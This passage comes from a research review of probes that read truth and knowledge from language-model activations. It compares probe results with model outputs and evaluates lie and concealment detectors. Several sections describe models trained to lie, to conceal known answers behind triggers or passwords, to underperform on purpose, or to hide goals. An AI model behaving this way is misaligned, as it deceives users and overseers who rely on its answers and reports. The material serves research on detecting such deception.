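Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but the slopes are neither AUROC points lost nor correlations. A slope equals a correlation when a researcher rescales both variables to the same spread, and a correlation can't go below −1. The slope for the non-linear probe on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, is −1.76. In another comparison, the same kind of probe on the same model and dataset has a slope of −0.53. It is therefore safer to compare slopes only within one analysis, as in the table.

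The slope can also miss a decline altogether. Translation lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity, so perplexity can't account for that loss.

P(True) falls faster than the probes, which can widen the measured gap between what a model states and what it knows. If both start near 0.96, the probe's lead grows as the text gets stranger, even though the model has gained no knowledge. The larger gap reflects only how much typos degrade each method. The pattern may reverse in larger models. Across the Llama 3.1 models, P(True) became slightly more robust with size, while the non-linear probe declined much more sharply at 70 billion parameters.

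### Fragile knowledge or misread text

Haller and colleagues take the falling AUROCs as evidence that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording. But typos may also lower AUROC by making a city's name unrecognisable to the model. Its activations may then fail to separate true statements about the city from false ones, even if its knowledge of the city is intact.

Several of the results fit both explanations. Noise could disrupt reading or recall, and either would lower P(True). The subset of correctly answered questions doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the model answered the original versions, not the altered ones. One could test the reading explanation directly by asking the model to restore each altered sentence, then comparing the AUROCs for the sentences it restores correctly and the ones it doesn't.

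The results on translated statements are the best evidence for fragile knowledge, because the French and Spanish sentences are well formed and the model did not assign them lower probability than the originals. But machine translation may have introduced errors that changed whether a statement was true.

The 70-billion-parameter model's P(True) held up while its probe failed, so the model could apparently still use at least some of the information. A third possibility, then, is that the information was at another token position, since Haller and colleagues' probes read only the final token. A low AUROC from a newly trained probe rules out the explanation that the direction merely moved, but it does not show that the knowledge is missing.

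### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes must also place every statement somewhere between true and false, even when the model has no basis for judging it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which names a city and a country that do not exist. A difference-of-means probe can still classify such a sentence as true or false with high confidence.

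They define three classes by how strongly a model's knowledge supports a statement and its negation, with a threshold above 0.5. If the threshold is 0.8, a statement with support of 0.9 counts as true, and one whose negation has support of 0.9 counts as false. If neither reaches 0.8, the statement counts as "neither". An ordinary probe's score of 0.5 can't identify this third class, because it might also mean that the probe had too little training or that the text is only a fragment, such as "Boston is in".

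Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three linear probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Each probe learns which tokens carry the strongest signal instead of always using the last one. The method combines the three scores into probabilities and leaves a statement unclassified if it fits none of the classes clearly. They tested it on 16 models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They report that models encode a third signal distinct from both true and false, and that the signals for truth and falsehood are not always opposites.

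The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A probe could recognise these statements by their unfamiliar names alone, much as Cheang and colleagues' probes may have detected unfamiliar subjects instead of wrong answers. A statement about a real place that a model happens not to have learned about is a harder case. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A researcher can label this false by looking at a map, but the map doesn't show whether a particular model has learned where Bissau is.

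## Whether the model's own output already holds what the probe finds

A crude reading of a model's output can create a stated-versus-known gap just as easily as a confounded probe can. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such gaps in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false statements (CREAK). Accuracy in per cent was:

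| Method | BoolQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-J | SciQ, GPT-2 | SciQ, GPT-J | CREAK, GPT-2 | CREAK, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 61.8 | 61.8 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 51.1 | 50.4 |
| Linear probe | 62.9 | 62.5 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of both | no gain | 62.7 | 79.7 | 90.5 | no gain | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's lead over the model's output to better calibration on uncertain answers. Suppose the output gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on 100 questions, but "yes" is right for only 40 of them. The model answers "yes" every time and gets 40 right. A probe that has learned to score these questions 0.4 answers "no" every time and gets 60 right, even though it can't tell which of the 100 questions have "yes" as the right answer.

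They sorted the disagreements into three types:

- confabulation, where the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure
- "deception", where both are confident and only the probe is right
- heterogeneity, where the probe and the output do well on different questions

The word "deception" is taken from earlier papers and does not imply intention. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many such cases, and the outputs on that dataset were close to 50% accurate. A model that gave every statement the same answer would also score about 50%, even if its probabilities ranked the statements well. Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts existed for CREAK.

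The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labels. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the original model on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a task that separates a model's answers from the ranking behind them. They gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The 600 arguments cover 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one, made by a single edit that usually adds or removes a negation.

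The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Half the conclusions were valid, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on 29 of the structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 30. Its AUROC was 0.964 and its accuracy 89.8%. A reader who compared only the accuracies, which differ by almost 40 points, might conclude that the model was hiding what it knew.

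The model's logit margin for YES over NO had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe or labels. That is 0.387 above guessing, compared with 0.464 for the probe. By that measure, the output already held about five sixths of what the probe found.

The probe partly measured how plausible a conclusion was rather than whether it followed from the premises. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, and 0.933 on negated conclusions. But when the edit only swapped the roles of words in the sentence, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The probe evidently does use the premises when the conclusion's wording gives little indication of the answer.

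### Moving the threshold

The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. In this invented example, V marks a valid conclusion and F a false one:

```
   NO <-- | --> YES
                            F    F   V   F  V    V
|---------|---------|---------|---------|---------|
-1        0         1         2         3         4
```

All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and gets three of six right. Yet the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid–false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.5 keeps the conclusions in the same order but correctly changes two answers to NO, so five of the six are right.

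Villuri and colleagues measure how badly the threshold is placed by

offset = average margin / standard deviation of the margins.

In the example, this is 2.87/0.69, or about 4.1. For Qwen3-0.6B, it was 4.6. One new threshold was chosen on 29 structures and applied to the 30th, and this was repeated for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Answering YES to the half of the questions with the highest margins worked equally well. That requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, but no labels for individual questions.

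The correction is specific to a prompt, and it worked less well when Villuri and colleagues applied it to prompts with different offsets. Estimating the offset from meaningless placeholder text also mostly failed, giving an accuracy of 55.9%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margin's AUROC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did more than shift every margin equally, since the correlation between the margin rankings with and without them was 0.79 rather than 1. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than with any threshold on the original margins. The reasoning presumably added information as well as moving the threshold.

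Villuri and colleagues also tested five models with varied wording, answer words and answer-word order. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC varied much less. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which had not been trained as an assistant, already had an offset of 2.6, so training on human preferences did not create the problem.

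### Larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger Qwen3 models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

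The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe with the free answers would suggest that more knowledge is hidden in the 8B model than in the 4B model, when the 8B model only followed the answer format less reliably.

The fall from 0.076 to 0.008 also overstates how much the probe's contribution shrank, because at 8B the margin alone was already within 0.020 of a perfect score. The probe closed about two thirds of the remaining gap at 0.6B and about two fifths at 8B.

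The probe's remaining advantage has some practical value. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe answered 63% of those correctly. But the probe also made about 30 errors on questions the model got right, so its overall accuracy was only slightly higher than the model's, at 95.0% against 93.2%.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three cases:

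| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a better threshold |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | about the same as the margin | neither |

"Concealed" means only that the model computes the verdict but its output logits don't reflect it, not that the model intends to hide anything. "Absent" means that a linear probe found nothing beyond the margin, though another method might find something.

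Qwen3-0.6B falls between cases. It is mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part, the probe's extra 0.076. Another result fits none of the three cases. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The output ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, so reversing the answers would correct the ranking, which no threshold could do.

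### An ant in a maze

The probe could score well on many of the logic questions by detecting plausibility, so Villuri and colleagues designed a second task without that cue. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid ("move 3 units left"), and the candidate answer gives its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length. A probe given only the candidate answer had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance.

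Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, and Villuri and colleagues class the knowledge as absent. This shows that the method doesn't always find hidden knowledge when a model's answers are useless.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, which are 0.087 and 0.204 above guessing. The output therefore held less than half of what the probe found, which doesn't fit the broader claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The probe's advantage of 0.118 was also larger than on the logic task, although surface cues could not have produced it. The output held more in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where the margin reached 0.799 and a new threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

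### Cues in the text of an answer

The logic and maze questions have one-word answers, so a probe can read only YES or NO from the answer text. Longer answers contain much more information. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves, a classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than probes did. Under strict grading by two language models, the classifier's AUROC on new structures was 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probes. The classifier did well because the models often failed by writing visibly incomplete fragments.

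The grading method also affected the result. A simpler method counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. Correctness then depended partly on wording, so probes could predict it by encoding the wording. The probes reached 0.856 on new structures, close to the text classifier's 0.870, even though the keyword method accepted almost three times as many answers as strict grading.

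Other studies find similar cues. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that wrong answers tend to be longer and that length alone often detects them as well as more sophisticated methods do. The question can also help predict whether the answer will be correct. Ashuach and colleagues tested an embedding model, which turns text into vectors but doesn't answer questions. On mathematics, probes on its vectors predicted whether a language model would answer correctly about as well as probes on that model's own activations. On factual questions, the probes on the embedding model did slightly worse.

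How much activations add to such cues depends on the task. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the length and token probabilities of answers to school mathematics problems gave an AUROC of 0.731. Activations alone gave 0.745 and both together gave 0.797, so the activations contained information that the visible features lacked. On logic puzzles, when the baseline also included proof depth and prompt length, activations added 0.032 on new questions, with a confidence interval that included zero.

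*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that activations improve predictions of correctness by at most about three points over features of the prompt. They add 7.4 points when the task is to predict whether a model will refuse or make something up. The paper argues that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the activations must encode it, whereas correctness also depends on facts that the model might not represent.

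The best evidence against a purely superficial explanation comes from a more natural task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on four models as they read responses written by other models. The probes detected content that the source text did not support, with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering and close to 0.5 on the other two tasks. Asking the models directly worked worse than probing them, though the probes had labelled training data and the prompts did not. One model almost never answered Yes. A misplaced threshold can't be the only reason it did badly, because its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was worse than chance on one task, at 0.421.

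### Whether an offset or surface cues explain gaps in K

An equal shift in every logit margin cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on the order of the answers and such a shift leaves that order unchanged. Their comparison already used the output's ranking, so it corresponds to the probe's 0.076 advantage on the logic task, not to the 40-point difference in accuracy. The 40% gap and the 0.076 advantage aren't directly comparable, because K is calculated by ranking answers to one question, while Villuri and colleagues' AUROC is calculated by ranking conclusions from many questions.

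Rounding can create ties in a ranking, however. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checked a sample of verdicts in which the losing answer had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, so two answers with different margins can receive the same probability, and K counts a tie as a failure. Ranking answers by their margins avoids this rounding. In the Volvo example, breaking the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" in favour of the correct answer would raise K for P(True) from 5/8 to 6/8, still below the probe's 8/8.

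A shift that differs between answers can change which one ranks first, as when a model favours option A whatever it contains. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found that probes for the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. Some of that gap could come from a preference for certain positions. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging each answer's logit over several orders of the options. Gekhman and colleagues scored one answer at a time, so position could not matter, but a model might still accept famous names such as "BMW" too readily. Their study did not test a correction for this.

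Surface cues, such as the standard form of the names, could also raise K because they differ between answers to the same question. Another such cue is odd or garbled text, which high-temperature sampling may have introduced into the probe's wrong training examples.

Gekhman and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses only the wording of the answers, though they did check that a few overlong answers, such as a name followed by an explanation, did not affect their findings. Villuri and colleagues' ten-feature classifier is not a substitute, because they used it on written conclusions rather than lists of names. It would take little work to get the missing baseline by training a text-only classifier on the same 2,000 questions and computing its K.

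*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) contains the closest existing check. Dingeto collected candidate answers to trivia questions from Gemma-2-9B's own samples and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong candidate. A readout of the activations picked a correct answer 71% of the time, compared with 54% for a text-only method and 42% for chance. Picking the answer the model gave most often was correct 56% of the time. In a version of the model trained to give wrong answers, the readout's lead over the text-only method was smaller, 74% against 68%. This suggests that wording explains some within-question rankings but not all. Gekhman and colleagues used different questions and a different readout, so these results don't show how much of their gap would remain.

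### Confident concealment

Dingeto's main experiments provide a case where reading the output more carefully recovers less than reading the activations. His method borrows from a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. It shows the model a multiple-choice question and reads the activation at the last token of each option. The recognition direction is the average, over questions the model knows, of

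activation of the correct option − average activation of the wrong options.

For a new question, the method takes the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognises. When a prompt told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew, the method identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

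A probe might succeed here by finding the model's false answer and choosing another, which would always be right when there are only two options. Dingeto checked for this by training on honest answers and testing on false ones. A two-option probe that had scored 0.985 fell to chance, while the recognition method still worked.

To detect concealment, he takes the highest recognition score and subtracts the score of the option the model chose. If option A has the highest score, 0.9, and the model answers C, which scores 0.2, the difference is 0.7. If it answers A, the difference is 0. The competing detector uses only the output probabilities, including their spread and maximum. The task was to distinguish Gemma-2-9B's concealed answers from its honest answers to the same questions.

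The output detector's AUROC was 0.99 when the model gave its false answers with little confidence, but it fell to 0.68 when the model was most confident. The internal detector stayed near 0.95 throughout. An invented example shows why:

| Answer | A (correct) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False, hesitant | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| False, confident | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

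The hesitant answer has an unusual spread of probabilities. The confident answer has the same spread as the honest one, so a detector that isn't given the correct option can't distinguish those two at any threshold.

This is the clearest evidence that activations can hold something the output of the same run doesn't show, though it comes from one model under one kind of concealment. It is weaker evidence of knowledge missing from all outputs, because Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in every rotation of the options when under no pressure to conceal. Asking the model again without the instruction to conceal would recover the answer, just as removing a flat-earther's system prompt does.

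Models trained to conceal are a harder test because an auditor may not know how to make them answer honestly. Dingeto studied one that answers wrongly unless the prompt contains a trigger, one that needs a password, and one that had undergone circuit-breaking, which is training meant to disrupt the processing behind dangerous answers. The detectors had to distinguish concealed answers from mere ignorance:

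| Model | Answer text only | Output probabilities | Activations | Output and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.718 | not reported |
| Password | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.892 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-breaking | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.899 |

The activations' advantage was much smaller here, and it disappeared on the circuit-broken model. Dingeto's explanation is that the password and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which shows in the output probabilities. Combining activations with output probabilities worked better than using either alone, so the activations still added information on both models. Many answers together can also reveal knowledge that no single answer does. Another model that Dingeto trained to conceal its knowledge chose the correct option only 11% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. A model can avoid correct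 answers that reliably only if it can still tell which they are.

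## Testing probes against planted knowledge and interventions

Probes for knowledge lack a reference to check against, because nobody has an independent record of what an ordinary model retained from its training data. Asking the model reveals only the knowledge that its output can express. Dingeto could check concealed answers against the model's honest ones, but that can't confirm a probe's readout for a fact that the model never states.

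Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by training specific knowledge into a model, so that they know in advance what it knows, or by changing a model's activations along the probe's direction to see whether its answers change.

### Why real deception is hard to label

The missing record is an even bigger problem for claims about dishonesty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. Labelling a reply as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

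Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. One test is to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at the door to be let out to play, even when its owner is clearly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining works.

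A second difficulty is that a model may be role-playing rather than lying. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist might. The reply would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation.

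A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. In contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK roles, and the effect of asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen was easier to reverse. If telling Gemini it was Qwen changed its belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was honest, even though it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. This problem applies to any gap between what a model states and what it knows, because researchers often establish what the model knows with one prompt and measure the gap with another.

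Smith and colleagues compare this with research on animals. We can often work out what a dog believes from what it does, because we have a fair idea of what it wants. We are unsure of both the beliefs and the aims of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

They also consider some ways to avoid the problem. One is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. This avoids having to determine the model's aims but still requires knowing its beliefs. Another is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which works when the model writes down its plan to deceive. But any deception it doesn't write down is then labeled honest, and a detector could score well just by detecting words about deceiving.

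### Models with a planted error

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make a particular kind of mistake whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. With "Alice" in the prompt, the models learned to answer correctly. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

| Prompt | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
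|---|---|---|
| 13 + 24 = 37 | True | False |
| 13 + 24 = 47 | False | True |
| 13 + 24 = 38 | False | False |

The other datasets have similar rules. In one, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output agree, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's prompts the two often disagree, so testing there shows which one the probe learned. In the hardest test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

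To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculate how much of the lost performance a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

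CCS recovered 54% in the hardest test when it trained on Alice's easy questions. Adding all the other unlabelled questions, including Bob's, to the training set reduced this to 15%.

Probes on the middle layers usually matched the correct answers on Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. The later layers still contained the information, since a new probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, which they could identify from Alice's prompts alone.

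These results show that a probe can keep tracking the correct answer after the model's output no longer does. It is less clear whether the model believes that answer. Probes trained on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts also kept following Bob's rule when tested on Alice's prompts. The activations apparently contain both answers whichever name appears, and the training labels determine which one a probe finds. Some prompts ask "Does Bob think that…?", so the answer the model was trained to give can correctly report Bob's opinion without conflicting with what the model knows.

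### What a test model has to show

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a valid test model must believe that its statement is false in the same context where it makes the statement. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to produce the words as a reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. Good evidence that the model still holds the contrary belief would be that the belief also affects how it handles tasks outside its training.

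Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can detect, so the tests may be easier than the cases they are meant to represent.

A survey of seven families of openly available test models found limited evidence of real beliefs in most of them. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The strongest evidence came from a model trained to assume that the user is female (or, in another version, male) and to deny knowing the user's gender. But on new tasks, the version trained to assume a female user assumed that the user was male 23% of the time.

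Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, another invents citations, and two more were trained to repeat the gender experiment. The researchers described each hidden behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's replies, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and trained the model on the results without the system prompt. They used only lies where the model's written reasoning mentioned the belief.

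The models had learned from written reasoning, which might not reflect what produced their answers, so Cooney and colleagues also tested some of them on unfamiliar tasks. In one, the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", where the verb's spelling depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the planted belief in 60% of these tasks for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. A model can sometimes complete the tasks without using the belief, so even a perfect test model wouldn't reach 100%.

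Three detectors that had worked well on models told to lie did much worse on these trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
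| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where that reasoning showed what the lying model believed.

Part of the fall in balanced accuracy seems to come from a badly placed threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. The drop in AUROC better measures how much information the probes lost, and it is still large.

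To find the cause, they gave the gender instructions as a system prompt to models that had not been fine-tuned. The instruction-trained probe and the output classifier did badly there too, so the type of lie seems to be part of the reason they fail. But the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

Cooney and colleagues report that an instruction-trained probe and a classifier based on output probabilities both had close to chance accuracy in many settings of Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of prompted and trained lies that Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) compiled. But Kretschmar and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, so some of these statements may not have contradicted what the model believed when it made them. They did check the beliefs of the test models they trained, but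 their male-gender model assumed a male user on only 49% of Cooney and colleagues' new tasks.

Smith and colleagues found a different labelling problem in an early version of one of the datasets. The model is told that a correct answer will help the user make a biological weapon, and is asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately explained that it had done so on purpose, so its answer was false but hardly an attempt to deceive. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.

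### Whether planted knowledge resembles learned knowledge

One objection to all these tests is that a model may store planted knowledge differently from what it learned in pretraining. An ordinary fact appears in many contexts over a long period of pretraining, whereas Cooney and colleagues planted each behaviour with about 2,000 questions. A probe might work on planted beliefs and fail on ordinary ones, or the reverse.

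Cooney and colleagues accept much of this. Their training method teaches a model to behave as if a prompt were still there, so the result may resemble prompted lying more than lying that arises by itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists how natural a test model's activations are among the properties worth measuring. According to its comparison of earlier work, Slocum and colleagues' study of implanted beliefs reported this property, but the work on "sleeper agents" and Marks and colleagues' work on a model with a hidden objective did not.

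The objection is weaker for the quirky models, because Mallen and colleagues planted mostly errors in them. The base models had presumably learned about cities and sums in pretraining, although training on Alice's correct answers may have made that knowledge easier to find. Mallen and colleagues usually fine-tuned by adding a small set of adjustable weights, and their best probing method then recovered 76% of the gap. When they retrained all the weights instead, it recovered 69%. The training method therefore affected the result, but the probe still worked after full retraining.

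In another partial reply, Smith and colleagues say they think that whether a belief holds up across contexts probably depends more on its content than on its origin. Slocum and colleagues found that training on invented documents implanted some beliefs but not others, and that implausible beliefs were less likely to take hold. If content does matter more than origin, planted beliefs are less of a special case, but researchers have to verify them like any other belief.

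More recent probes did far better on hidden goals. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both deny having the same goal, though only one of them is lying. Its probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe was a small transformer that combined many tokens and layers, trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in a conversation. This suggests that Cooney and colleagues' low scores were at least partly due to weak probes. However, the two models were trained differently, so the probe might detect that one of them was trained on the goal without detecting any belief that the denial is false.

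### Steering along the probe's direction

The second remedy is steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. It does not require knowing what the model knows. If the model uses that direction to represent truth, steering should change its answers. Marks and Tegmark used steering to make models treat false statements as true. When Dingeto added his recognition direction to a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

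Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best separates true from false is also the best for steering. They compared a whole series of directions, given up to scale by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ.

Δ is the difference of means, Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. A small λ makes the probe avoid dimensions that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means.

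Suppose an activation has two numbers, which vary independently within each class with variances of 4 and 0.25, and that Δ is (2, 1). Scaled so that the larger weight is 1, the directions are:

| λ | Weight on first number | Weight on second number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.52 |

Truth shifts the first number more, but that number is also much noisier, so the best probe relies mainly on the second. If the model bases its answer mainly on the first number, steering along the best probe's direction will have little effect.

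Sadeghi and Becker ran this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, for truthfulness on TruthfulQA and positive or negative sentiment in reviews. A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for the true answer 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. In 59 of 60 cases across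 ten layers of each model, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe was.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over guessing, while the transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

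### What a changed answer shows

Successful steering shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it represents truth, because directions for other properties can have the same effect, as Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text did. A direction might also make a model more inclined to agree, or favour the way true answers are usually worded. Sadeghi and Becker both estimated and tested their truthfulness directions on TruthfulQA, so some of the effect may be specific to that dataset.

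Shkolnikov argues that making a model's output more truthful shows that the intervention controls something associated with truthful output, but doesn't explain why the model gave a false answer. The same intervention might work on both a model that repeats a common misconception and one that is trying to mislead.

Random directions are a useful control because some answers change very easily. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The share of these questions that each model declined to answer rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions with the same side effect. Most of the effect therefore came from the chosen direction, but steering in a random direction would have produced part of it.

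A more demanding test is whether steering a statement towards "true" also changes what the model concludes from it. Schouten and colleagues came close to this when they intervened on premises. Even this test can't distinguish "true" from "accepted in this conversation", since a model should draw the same conclusions from either.

### What an unchanged answer shows

If steering has no effect, the model may still contain the information. The truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested predicted the labels almost perfectly but steered the model weakly, even though another direction from the same data steered it much better. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction was also accurate but did not steer the model towards correct answers.

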